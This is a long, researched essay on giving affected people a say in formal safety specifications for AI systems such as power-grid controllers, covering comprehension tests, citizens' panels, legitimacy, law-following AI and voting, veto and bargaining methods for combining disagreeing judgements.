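Reviewers also need to look for counterexamples, meaning histories that obey the rule but that nobody would want. One participant in Hurley and her co-authors' study imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and asked whether the rules would let it get caught. Grid reviewers could imagine a controller that wants to annoy them as much as the rules allow, which might well lead them to the trick of cutting a street off for two minutes at a time. Most people seem unlikely to do this unprompted. When Kaufman and her co-authors asked ten programmers to think aloud, the programmers used failing examples mainly to confirm problems they already suspected. Hurley and colleagues suggest that computers could generate edge cases automatically, and that lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants might be good at finding them, but they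 did not test either idea.

Language models can write scenarios too, but they may misread a requirement the same way the drafters did. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) reports that 14 of GPT-5's test cases were wrong, including 13 that it wrongly labelled as violating a requirement. Three of the errors came from reading "users can see ads" as "users must see ads". Drafters should therefore check each scenario against the formula by computer and ask a person about any mismatch.

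No matter how many examples a reviewer approves, some formulas will agree on all of them and differ on other cases. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) studies when a finite set of examples can single out one formula, and finds that some kinds of example are more powerful than others. Plain-language restatements are still useful because they cover the whole rule and tell people what to look for. But given the evidence against relying on restatements, they should come with examples.

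### A test before the signature

Asking people whether they understand a rule is a poor test, because confidence says so little about accuracy. Researchers still do something close to it. *SpecSyn* (2026) had 17 graduate students rate how well specifications helped them understand programs, and took the good ratings as a sign that the specifications were useful for human understanding. A better procedure would make people predict what a rule does before asking whether they approve of it:

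1. Give reviewers a plain-language restatement and several practice histories, with feedback on each.
2. Show them 12 new histories, six that the rule allows and six that it forbids, and ask which are which. Include borderline cases and common misreadings.
3. Ask what would change if a detail were different, such as a cut that lasts an hour longer.
4. Give some reviewers a version with a deliberate fault, having warned everyone that this may happen, and see how many find it.
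5. Only then ask whether the rule *should* allow each history, and whether they approve of it as a whole.
6. Investigate every objection that comes with a history, however many people approve.

Ten out of 12 would be a reasonable pass mark, because someone who calls every history "allowed" will get six, and someone who guesses at random has about a 2% chance of getting ten or more. Organisers can use the deliberate faults to estimate how often their reviewers catch a bad rule, then use that estimate instead of an invented 30% in the calculation for 11 reviewers.

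The mix of question types matters because different types measure different things. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested how well people understood recommendations made for a group. "What if" questions were harder than spotting errors and took about three times as long. A test with only easy questions could make understanding look better than it is.

No published study appears to have tried the whole procedure on people affected by a safety specification. The experiments on reading temporal logic also left out limits on probability. One simulated evening can't show whether a controller stays within a limit of one in a thousand, so reviewers would need separate questions about how often the specification allows an event to happen, perhaps with a picture of a thousand years with one marked.

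A comprehension test could easily become a way to exclude people. Engineers will pass more often than patients, so if only those who pass may object, the person on the ventilator could lose her say because she misread "until". When scores are low, the drafters should first suspect the explanation, rewrite it, choose better examples and test again. Meanwhile, anyone who fails can still say which evenings she could not live through.

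## Public deliberation and the authority to decide

A person on a ventilator can say which power cuts she could not survive, but someone else decides whether the safety rule will forbid them, and she can fairly ask what gives them the right. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over setting risk thresholds because governments have not agreed on any. They say this subverts democracy, since the thresholds determine how much harm to human life is acceptable. Their main concern is military AI, but the same objection would apply to a grid company that chose its own risk threshold, such as one in a thousand.

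### What could give a rule its authority

The oldest justification for the authority to decide is consent. John Locke held that a government's power over people rests on their agreement to it. In a hospital, this would mean that software may rank patients for treatment only if each of them has accepted the ranking rule. But an unconscious patient cannot accept anything, and a patient whom the rule places last has good reason to refuse. Locke argued that consent can be tacit, so that someone who travels on a country's roads has in effect accepted its laws. David Hume replied that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea. Households that cannot leave the electricity grid are in much the same position.

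If everyone can't agree, a smaller group that resembles them might. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, suggest that a system should answer to the people it affects, and to all of humanity only if it affects everyone. A panel on the power grid should therefore resemble the people who depend on the grid. But a panel can match their average opinion and still badly misrepresent the subgroups among them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right. Their example concerns language models, but a panel could misjudge ventilator users and everyone else in the same way.

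A fair procedure gives people a reason to accept a result they think is wrong. People who lose an election usually accept it because their votes counted equally. In a hospital, this would require giving each participant, whether surgeon or patient, an equal vote and the same chance to speak. But even a fair procedure can't stop a majority from voting to let the batteries of a few ventilator users run down.

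Other philosophers look at the reasons behind a rule. John Rawls thought political power was legitimate when free and equal citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse its basic principles. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in 2020. He argued that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, instead of trying to identify the one true morality. One method he considers is Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose a rule without knowing who they will be. A grid customer would choose the order in which customers lose power before learning whether she is the one with the ventilator. Gabriel and his colleagues later tested the method with a harvesting game in which an AI assistant could help the players. Those who did not know their position were more likely to want the assistant to help the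 worst-off player. Still, good reasons sometimes support both sides, as when the choice is between sparing homes with medical equipment and sharing the power cuts evenly.

The last account concerns what happens after the decision. Philip Pettit argues that people are dominated when others can interfere in their lives without being answerable to them, so they need a real chance to contest what is done. Seth Lazar judges any use of power by what it is for, how it is exercised, and who holds it, and argues that those who govern through algorithms owe the public explanations good enough to judge all three. A hospital would have to publish its weights, explain to Ana why Ben got the lung, and have appeals heard by someone who can change the weights. This protects future patients better than it protects Ana, who may die before an appeal succeeds.

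Because each account fails at a different point, a sensible process would draw on several. A panel chosen by lot can represent the public, follow a fair procedure and publish its reasons. Most panels dissolve after they report, so a separate body is needed to hear appeals.

### A panel on the ventilator rule

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2024) describes the basic form of public deliberation. The organisers first define the decision to be made, called the remit, and the population it concerns. A representative part of that population, usually chosen by lot, makes the key decisions. An outside firm often runs the process, much as a specialist company might run an election.

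Suppose an energy regulator asks a panel how long the grid controller may leave a home that has medical equipment without power, and whether the limit should lapse in a severe storm. The organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen households and draw 100 people from those who reply, balancing the group by age, income and region. They pay the panel members so that people on low wages can attend.

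The lottery will almost certainly miss the people with the most at stake. If, for illustration, one person in 5,000 depends on a ventilator at home, a panel of 100 has about a 2% chance of including one. The organisers therefore need to reserve seats for such people or set up a second panel of patients and carers. They should decide how much the second panel's views will count before anyone knows what they are.

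Members then receive a briefing that both engineers and patients' groups have checked, along with sample evenings to judge as practice. They question a network engineer, a respiratory nurse, a ventilator user and the manager of a factory that would lose power instead. They should also be able to call other witnesses, because the sponsor may overlook someone relevant, such as the relative who changes the ventilator's batteries at night.

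This panel would differ most from an ordinary citizens' assembly in its drafting. An ordinary assembly can recommend "better protection for vulnerable households" and leave officials to work out the meaning. On this panel, a technical drafter would turn each proposal into a formal rule between sessions, check it for conflicts, and return with examples of evenings that the rule permits. If members find any of them unacceptable, they revise the proposal. This could easily take several weekends.

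The panel votes on each choice separately as well as on the whole set, so that an unpopular storm exception can't pass just because it is bundled with a popular limit. It publishes the vote counts and any minority statement. The regulator then replies to each recommendation in writing by a fixed date and gives reasons for any changes. Panel members should also see the final formula, since an engineer may unintentionally change its meaning while making it easier to prove.

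### Panels on health and energy

In 2019 two citizens' juries in England considered how much explanations from AI systems should matter. Each had 18 members and sat for five days. Jurors compared three imaginary systems, in which greater accuracy came with poorer explanations. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, helped to commission the juries and drew on them for its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which tells organisations to consider the context.

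The jurors had real influence, though on guidance rather than on any hospital's software. Their votes show only whether they preferred accuracy or explanation, not how many misdiagnosed strokes they would accept in exchange for an explanation, because the organisers had fixed how accurate each system was.

Electricity customers in Texas had more effect on what was built. Between 1996 and 1998, eight utilities there held deliberative polls, in which a random sample of customers, typically around 200, answered a survey, spent a weekend with briefing papers and experts, and then answered the survey again. On average, the share willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52% to 84%. The utilities used the results in plans they submitted to the state regulator. In 1999 Texas adopted a renewable energy requirement, and it later led the country in wind power. Windy land and federal tax credits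 also helped.

People surveyed before and after a discussion may change their views for reasons unrelated to it. To account for this, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used control groups when it studied proposals in a Colorado law on AI, covering healthcare, work and housing. It compared 202 participants from across the United States with 273 people who did not take part, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 people who did not.

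Panels of this kind are expensive. Climate Assembly UK, which covered electricity among other subjects, brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020 and cost about £520,000, or £4,800 per member. That price seems modest for a national grid rule, but few individual hospitals could afford it for their triage software. House of Commons committees commissioned the assembly, so ministers had not promised to act on its recommendations.

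### A food charity's algorithm

One group of stakeholders built the rule itself instead of only advising on it. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes calls from shops and caterers with food about to expire, picks an organisation to receive it, and finds a volunteer to drive it there. Dispatchers matched donations to recipients by hand, sometimes more than 100 times a day each, and often chose the most convenient option. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save work and share the food more fairly. But donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poorer areas means longer drives, and volunteers may stop signing up.

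Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year helping the people involved settle that trade-off. They recruited 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one, and paid them $10 an hour. The participants were three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors.

Each participant first compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as distance from the donor, local poverty and time since the last donation. A program learned a model of her priorities from these choices. She could also build a second model herself by scoring each factor, then answer more comparisons to test it. Finally, she looked at decisions from both models and chose the model that represented her better.

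When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the software uses a points system to combine the rankings. The dispatcher sees the leading options with their points, the average rank each group gave them and the features that make them stand out.

When tested on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency. Participants trusted it, thought it fair, and were confident that their models represented their beliefs. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. A hospital might find learning about such inconsistencies as useful as the algorithm.

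The study's weak point is who took part. All three staff finished the individual sessions, but only two of the six donors did, so donors went from about a quarter of the group to an eighth. All but one of the participants were white. None of the people who eat the food took part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know nothing about how the food reaches them and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. A pantry worker probably knows what her clients need, but she also has an interest in regular deliveries to her own pantry. The researchers planned to include clients later.

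The findings on trust come from volunteers for a long project, and those who found it pointless were probably more likely to leave. The researchers also chose the algorithm's factors. They kept those that stakeholders mentioned most often and that had reliable data, so the algorithm could not include a concern that nobody recorded, even if many people shared it.

The method is attractive for safety specifications mainly because participants produce something a computer can run, so no official has to interpret their advice afterwards. Oddly, though, the models go on voting after the participants have finished. In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali discuss projects that use language models in a similar way, to predict people's judgements of policies and represent them in a decision. They would keep such models out of formal democratic decisions, partly because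 taking part has value in itself. A points system for sharing out surplus bread may not need that much protection, but a rule about whose ventilator is stopped does, and participants should at least vote in person on the final text of such a rule.

### How much power the public gets

Aviv Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation says on its page *Adoption* that its ARIA-funded project designs and coordinates deliberative processes that define formal safety specifications for advanced AI. The foundation has also produced a sample guide for organisations that want to hire a firm to run a deliberative panel. It does not appear to have published results from a panel that wrote a specification, and it concedes in its *Frequently asked questions* that the promise of deliberation "outpaces current practice".

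Its most developed tool is the framework in *Democratic AI is Possible*, whose first version predates the ARIA grant. The framework has six levels, defined by how much power an organisation hands over. The grid examples below are invented.

| Level | Who decides | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation alone | The company sets the limit on power cuts |
| 1 | The organisation, after hearing the public | A panel recommends a limit and the company makes what it likes of it |
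| 2 | The public by default | The panel writes a usable rule, which the company can change only on grounds fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The public | The company must adopt the rule unless it proves infeasible |
| 4 | The public, with automatic triggers | A winter with too many cuts starts a new binding panel |
| 5 | A standing democratic system | Public bodies also decide when and how panels meet |

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision harms or benefits outsiders, when they can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Two plausible examples they give are AI systems that help run large-scale utilities and the thresholds a powerful model must meet before release.

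AI developers rank low by this measure. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and judged principles for an AI model. Anthropic edited the principles and trained a research model on them, but used only one of them to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues put this project at level 1, along with Meta's Community Forums on AI. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 in its binding rulings on individual posts, but it was not designed to represent the public.

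OpenAI has since asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of a set of difficult prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Staff and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

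Public input did change the written rules, which is more than most such exercises achieve. But the 80% agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because participants never reviewed the document and the model that applied it had already learned from data on human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's training rather than the text. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the amendments matched what they meant.

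The public had less influence over the parts of the Model Spec that most resemble a safety specification. The document ranks its rules by authority, and OpenAI was less willing to adopt changes to higher-ranked rules. Users cannot switch off the highest-ranked rules. OpenAI had some grounds for caution, since participants judged replies one at a time and did not have to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate millions of voters. Participants could have considered that question in a longer deliberation.

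OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such exercises. But as of late 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have given a public panel a binding say over its models' rules.

### Who sets the question, and who is missing

Critics of panels object that the sponsor chooses the question. OpenAI picked the prompts, and the organisers of the English juries picked the three systems. A grid company could ask a panel whether a four-hour limit should become three, and never ask whether it should build another power station. Defenders answer that outsiders can help write the remit, and that panels can have the right to add to it. At levels 4 and 5 the sponsor also loses control over when a panel meets. These are good remedies, but somebody has to write the first remit, normally the organisation with the budget.

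Another objection is that 100 people should not decide for millions. One reason is statistical: if 60 of the 100 vote for a limit, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so support among the public, after the same deliberation, might be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The more fundamental reason is that the rest of the public did not choose the panel's members and have not heard what they heard. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that expecting everyone else to go along with a panel amounts to asking them for blind deference. People already defer to engineers and committees who are fewer in number and much less like them, but this shows only that a panel would be an improvement. It seems better to have the panel publish its reasons and let an elected or legally accountable body adopt the rule, so that people outside the panel have somebody to remove from office.

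AI could let many more people take part in public deliberation by summarising what they write and finding points of agreement. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation. Whoever controls the summaries could shape the result without anyone noticing, which is a smaller risk when a panel meets in person.

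Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, use the term "democracy washing" for panels that are only for show, and say the most important remedy is to give the processes real power over decisions. Ovadya and colleagues want that too, but warn that a binding decision from an unrepresentative or poorly informed panel could be worse than no panel. A regulator with a legal duty to protect supply also may not be allowed to hand over the decision. Level 2 looks like the best fit for a grid rule. At that level, the panel's text takes effect unless the regulator rejects it on grounds announced in advance, such as a conflict with the law or a proof that no controller could comply. This keeps the regulator responsible and makes it embarrassing to ignore the panel.

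### Taking the rule from existing law

Legislators have already decided some of the questions a panel would face, so existing law may offer a shortcut. Cullen O'Keefe's project "Law-following AI", which ARIA funds, starts from the idea that engineers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the people using the agents tell them to break it. O'Keefe and his co-authors want the law to treat such agents as having legal duties but not rights. They worry most about an agent that would help its owner commit any crime.

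Law has more authority as a source of specifications than any panel of 100 people. Elected representatives passed much of it, it binds even those who voted against it, courts hear disputes about its meaning, and people know how to campaign to change it. It also protects minorities from the panel's decisions, so a hospital may not rank patients by race even if the panel votes for it.

British law requires organisations to make "reasonable" adjustments for disabled people, and a court can decide what was reasonable after looking at the facts of one case. But an engineer needs a number, because a verifier must have the answer beforehand for every case. If a lawyer at the grid company decides that "reasonable" means no more than four hours without power, she has made the choice that Parliament left open, and the four-hour limit does not have Parliament's authority. Errors in translation, such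 as turning "may" into "must", would further weaken any claim that the specification has that authority.

An agent that can decline to act can take the cautious reading whenever the law is unclear. A grid controller in a shortage has to cut somebody off, so more caution towards the ventilator user means less caution towards another street. The law may also not address the question. For example, it probably doesn't specify exactly how many points of urgency should outweigh a better chance of survival. Or it may be out of date, as Britain's three-hour reliability standard seems to be.

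Ovadya and colleagues argue against leaving the missing rules to governments alone, without panels. They say that government action is crucial but too slow to be enough, that the organisations building AI know more about the details, and that AI companies operate across borders. The last point is weaker for a national grid, which already has a regulator.

The two routes fit together fairly well if law sets the outer limits and a panel fills in what the law leaves open. Company lawyers would then not have to settle the meaning of "reasonable" alone, and the panel could not vote to discriminate. To connect public input to AI systems, the AI & Democracy Foundation is also exploring an approach modelled on case law. For the grid, a panel might decide cases about particular evenings and give its reasons, and later panels could follow those rulings or explain why they depart from them. The verifier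 would still need a general rule, and two drafters could infer different rules from the same precedents.

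## Combining judgements when stakeholders disagree

A panel can deliberate for six weekends and still disagree about how long the grid controller may leave a home without power. The verifier needs a single specification, so somebody has to combine the members' judgements, by majority vote or some other method.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example of a majority vote choosing an option that many voters rank last. Sixty people rank option a first, b second and c last, while 40 others rank b first, c second and a last. A majority vote picks a, even though nobody ranks b last. That may be right for a president, since 60% of the public would oppose b. But if the options are meeting times, the hall will be half empty, and if they are terms for ending an armed conflict, the fighting will probably go on. A rule about power cuts is more like the peace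 terms than the presidency, because people who lose the vote can't leave the grid and some of them could die.

### Three reasons to block an option

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which each person ranks the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The method returns the set of options that have society's "collective consent", rather than a single winner. The set may contain every option, a few or none, and somebody chooses from it later. This suits a safety specification, which also defines what is acceptable and leaves the controller free within those limits. The paper comes from Markus Brill's ARIA-funded project, and one example in the paper is deciding which actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval.

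Dong and colleagues give three reasons for society to withhold consent from an option:

- Too few people accept it.
- It does disproportionate harm to a cohesive minority.
- A clearly better option exists.

An *approval threshold* removes options with low support, keeping every option that at least a fixed share of people accept, such as half. It is easy to explain because each option is judged separately. But it counts only how many people accept an option, so 20 people who reject it over mild, unrelated complaints count the same as 20 who all fear the same fatal outcome.

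To protect minorities, the paper adapts an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981, which lets a group block a share of the options in proportion to its size. Under the resulting *disapproval veto core*, a group of s people out of n blocks an option if none of them marked it acceptable and:

share of all options that every member prefers to it > 1 − s/n

The members must all prefer the *same* options to the one they block. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows why with an example in which one person ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Each can block her own worst option, which leaves the compromise b. If they could also block b together because each prefers some other option to it, no options would remain.

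The disapproval veto core can still let through an option that almost everyone rejects, as long as the objectors disagree about what would be better. The *approval-weighted veto core* prevents this by comparing the group's size with the number of people who accept the option:

share of all options that every member prefers to it > 1 − s/(number who accept it)

An option with few supporters is therefore easier to block, and one that fewer than half accept never survives.

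### Twenty people and a hundred limits

Suppose 20 members of a 100-person panel depend on medical equipment at home. The panel considers 100 possible limits on how long a power cut to such a home may last, from six minutes to ten hours in steps of six minutes. The 20 have batteries that last four hours, so they prefer shorter limits and reject every limit above four hours. The other 80 members accept all 100 limits.

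The 20 all prefer the 79 shorter limits, 79% of the options, to the eight-hour limit. Under the disapproval veto core, they cannot block the eight-hour limit because they would have to prefer more than 1 − 20/100, or 80%, of the options to it. The approval-weighted version lowers this threshold to 1 − 20/80, or 75%, because 80 people accept the limit, so the 20 can block it.

Dong and colleagues define a group's *veto power* as the share of options it can block, whatever everyone else reports. The table gives the veto power of the 20 and the result for these ballots.

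| Method | Veto power of 20 people | Limits removed | Longest cut still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 0 | 0 | 10 hours |
| Disapproval veto core | 20% | 19 | 8 hours 6 minutes |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 25% | 24 | 7 hours 36 minutes |
| Disapproval veto core with double power | 40% | 39 | 6 hours 6 minutes |
| Approval-weighted veto core, then removal of clearly worse options | 25% | 60 | 4 hours |

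(The 20 remove 19 limits instead of 20, and 24 instead of 25, because the formulas require *more than* the stated share.)

Doubling everyone's veto power would also ensure that no option survives without majority support, but it would give every small group twice its proportional share. The approval-weighted version mainly increases the power of larger groups. A group of five gets 5.3%, rather than the 10% it would get from doubling, while a group of 40 gets 67%.

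The approval-weighted version has another advantage. Suppose the 20 use the disapproval veto core to block a limit of 8 hours 12 minutes, since they prefer 81% of the options to it. Ten more people then join the panel and also reject the limit, because they think it is too short. The 20 are now a smaller share of the panel, so the share of options they must prefer to the limit in order to block it rises from 80% to 81.8%, and the limit passes because more people oppose it. Under the approval-weighted version, the threshold stays at 75% because the number who accept the limit has not changed, so the 20 can still block it.

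Even so, the approval-weighted veto core leaves 36 limits that are longer than the batteries would last. To rule these out, the 20 stakeholders would need to block 60% of the menu, but their share of the seats lets them block only 25%.

Only the third reason for blocking, that a clearly better option exists, gives them what they need. Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs. A person counts in favour of one option if she accepts it and rejects the other, or if she rejects both but prefers it. Majorities can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, so the method keeps every option that beats or ties with each of the others, either directly or through a chain of such comparisons. If some options are acceptable to everyone, the method keeps only those. Here all 100 people accept the limits up to four hours, so the method drops the longer ones.

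### Tests on kidneys, elections and driving

Dong and colleagues ran the methods on five datasets. The next table counts the cases in which two of the simpler methods allowed at least one option that they arguably should have blocked.

| Data | Cases | Majority approval admits an option that the disapproval veto core blocks | Disapproval veto core admits an option that fewer than half accept |
|---|---|---|---|
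| AI replies to ethical prompts | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Computer-generated votes | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Self-driving car dilemmas | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted veto core avoided both faults in every case, as its definition guarantees. It accepted about as many options as majority approval did, so it added protection with little loss of flexibility. Also removing clearly worse options was much stricter, and reduced the 100 kidney recipients in each case to nearly one.

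The kidney result is striking, but it rests partly on simulated data. The researchers took the weights that 301 survey respondents gave to eight features of a patient, then simulated 100 patients per case with random features. They counted a respondent as accepting a patient if that respondent's weights gave the patient a score above zero. No respondent judged any of these patients, and people's answers to such questions can change from one sitting to the next. The 37-in-60 figure is good evidence that the two methods can often disagree, but a hospital's real patients and ballots might produce a very different rate.

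The kidney data also show that minority vetoes in general can be used against people who have no vote. In this test, respondents vote on patients, and the method lets a minority who share a low opinion of a patient block that patient. The formulas treat a shared prejudice in the same way as a shared fear of dying in a power cut. Legal limits on what a group may block would help.

### Mixtures that everyone accepts

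Sometimes no single option is acceptable to everyone but a mixture is. A company might, for example, send 90% of its traffic to a capable but risky AI model and 10% to a sturdier one. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), also supported by ARIA, study how to find such mixtures. In their model, each person scores every option from 0 to 1 and accepts a mixture if her average score, weighted by how often each option comes up, reaches her personal minimum.

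Their example has three people and three options, here called A, B and C. Each person rejects at least one option, and every option has someone who rejects it. The mixture that works uses A 25% of the time, B 60% and C 15%:

| Person | A | B | C | Minimum | Average score | Chance of a score below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 | 40% |
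| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 85% |

Person 1's average, for instance, is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64.

Nobody has to state these scores. The program offers a mixture and the person answers yes or no. Person 3 rejects A and accepts C, so the program offers her mixtures of the two. She accepts when C makes up a half, a quarter or an eighth, and refuses at a sixteenth. More questions would show that she needs C at least one time in eight. With three options, two such turning points are enough to work out every mixture she would accept. The program then looks for a mixture that suits everyone it has questioned in detail and offers it to the others. It questions in detail only someone who refuses. This can save a lot of work when there are thousands of stakeholders and few options.

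The search can also end in a proof that no acceptable mixture exists. In the simplest case, two people each want their own favourite at least 60% of the time. In the three-person example, raising person 3's minimum from 0.3 to 0.4 would leave no mixture acceptable to all three, although any two of them could still agree.

With such a proof, the organisers know to change the menu instead of continuing to look for a compromise. The proof also shows where the conflict lies, because a small group, with at most as many members as there are options, is always enough to demonstrate it. If the three people were a grid operator, a factory and a ventilator user, the company would know it had to add a fourth option, such as lending the ventilator user a larger battery.

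The method's weakness is that it relies on average scores. Person 3 accepts the mixture, yet 85% of the time she gets an option that she scores below her minimum. Whichever option comes up, at least one of the three people scores it below their minimum. This may be fine if the scores measure inconvenience and the options alternate from week to week. But if person 3's score of 0.2 means that her ventilator stops, getting a better option in a later week doesn't make up for it.

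The model can partly address this. She could score any option that might kill her at 0 and every other option at 1, and set her minimum at 0.9999. She would then accept a mixture only if the dangerous options together came up at most one time in 10,000. But she would have to judge tiny probabilities in a series of yes-or-no questions, which people may do badly. It seems safer for the drafters to remove the dangerous options before any mixing.

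Requiring unanimity also lets one stubborn person block any agreement. Organisers could instead look for the mixture that the most people accept, but Choo and colleagues prove that finding it is computationally intractable in general, even when everyone's scores are known. This approach would also tend to leave out whoever is hardest to satisfy, who may well be the person on the ventilator.

### Priorities for when every choice breaks a rule

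A grid controller in a shortage has to act even if the panel has accepted none of the options. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they designed for this situation at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, such as the number of seconds a car spends over the speed limit. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less. No outcome is forbidden, so the car can always pick the least bad one.

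In one of their examples, a car approaches an obstacle. The car can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority. If keeping to the lane comes next, the car squeezes past, but if keeping a safe distance comes next, it crosses the boundary. On the grid, swapping the order of "protect homes with medical equipment" and "share the cuts evenly" could similarly decide whether a ventilator user's street has its power cut in turn with the others.

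Rulebooks don't require a complete ranking. Two rules may have equal rank or be incomparable, as damage to property and harm to animals might be. Leaving them incomparable accurately records that nobody has settled a hard choice. But the car still has to choose an action, so developers fill in the missing priorities until the order is complete. Censi and colleagues say the priorities should ideally come from national regulations based on public discourse. The company decides any priorities that the regulations leave open.

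A strict order can also be harsh. If protecting ventilator users comes first, sparing one of them a single minute without power outweighs sparing a thousand other homes a freezing night. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a risk threshold. Outcomes with risk below that threshold count as equally good on that rule, so the choice between them can depend on lower-priority rules.

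The threshold then matters as much as the order. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 metres a second towards pedestrians on a pavement:

- If it keeps its speed, the chance that someone steps into the road is 0.1%.
- If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some pedestrians think it is letting them cross, but a collision would be less severe.
- If it brakes hard, the chance is 2%, but it stops in time.
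- If it moves one metre sideways, it avoids a collision but leaves its lane.

Although avoiding pedestrians always has the highest priority, any of the four actions can be the best one, depending on whether the designers judge actions by the probability of a collision or by the worst case, and on how much risk they allow. A panel that voted only on the order of the rules would therefore not have decided what the car does.

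### Splitting the difference

Parties who can negotiate may prefer bargaining to voting. The best-known bargaining method, from the mathematician John Nash, measures each party's gain against what it would get if talks failed, and picks the deal that maximises the product of those gains.

Suppose a patients' group and a factory have to divide 12 hours of reserve power, and each extra hour is worth the same to the party that gets it. If they fail to agree, the patients get two hours, the factory gets six, and the other four go to waste. Nash's solution maximises

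(patients' hours − 2) × (factory's hours − 6)

which gives the patients four hours and the factory eight. Each gains two. If the fallback were four hours each, they would end up with six each. The solution therefore favours whoever suffers less from a breakdown in talks. A ventilator user, who might die without a deal, has a terrible bargaining position. A regulator can correct for this by replacing the real fallback with a fair one, such as a legal minimum supply for homes with medical equipment, but then the regulator has made much of the decision.

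Another method, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Under the first fallback, if the patients' batteries can store only three extra hours while the factory can use all four, the patients gain about 1 hour 43 minutes and the factory about 2 hours 17 minutes. Nash's solution still gives them two hours each. Someone who thinks need should count may object that the patients lose 17 minutes merely because their batteries are small.

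Vetoes and bargaining are closely related when there are only two parties. In that case, Moulin's original veto core consists of the options that both parties rank in their top half, excluding any option for which an alternative is better for one party and no worse for the other. Ianovski and Kondratev note that nearly every rule for choosing an arbitrator picks from this set.

Two parties can also look for a weaker statement that neither rejects. For example, one person might prefer saving one adult and four children to saving two adults, three children and three dogs, while another prefers the reverse. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, suggest that the two people might agree on a comparison that leaves out the dogs, such as that saving the first group is at least as good as saving two adults and three children. The paper proves that such a middle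 ground may not exist, and that there may be several incompatible ones.

### Answers that are not sincere

Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, and Choo and colleagues set strategic answers aside. This is a serious gap, because a party with money at stake has good reason to exaggerate.

In the example of the panel with the four-hour batteries, suppose that 25 of the other 80 members manage factories. They would accept any limit, but longer cuts to homes leave more power for factories, so they falsely reject every limit below five hours and say they prefer longer ones. No limit is acceptable to everyone any more. When the method compares four hours with five, 20 people accept only the shorter limit and 25 claim to accept only the longer one, so five hours wins. It also beats every longer limit, because the 20 prefer it. The veto doesn't help the 20 either, since they prefer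 only 49% of the options to the five-hour limit and need more than 75%. The most protective method in the earlier table now sets a five-hour limit, an hour longer than the batteries last.

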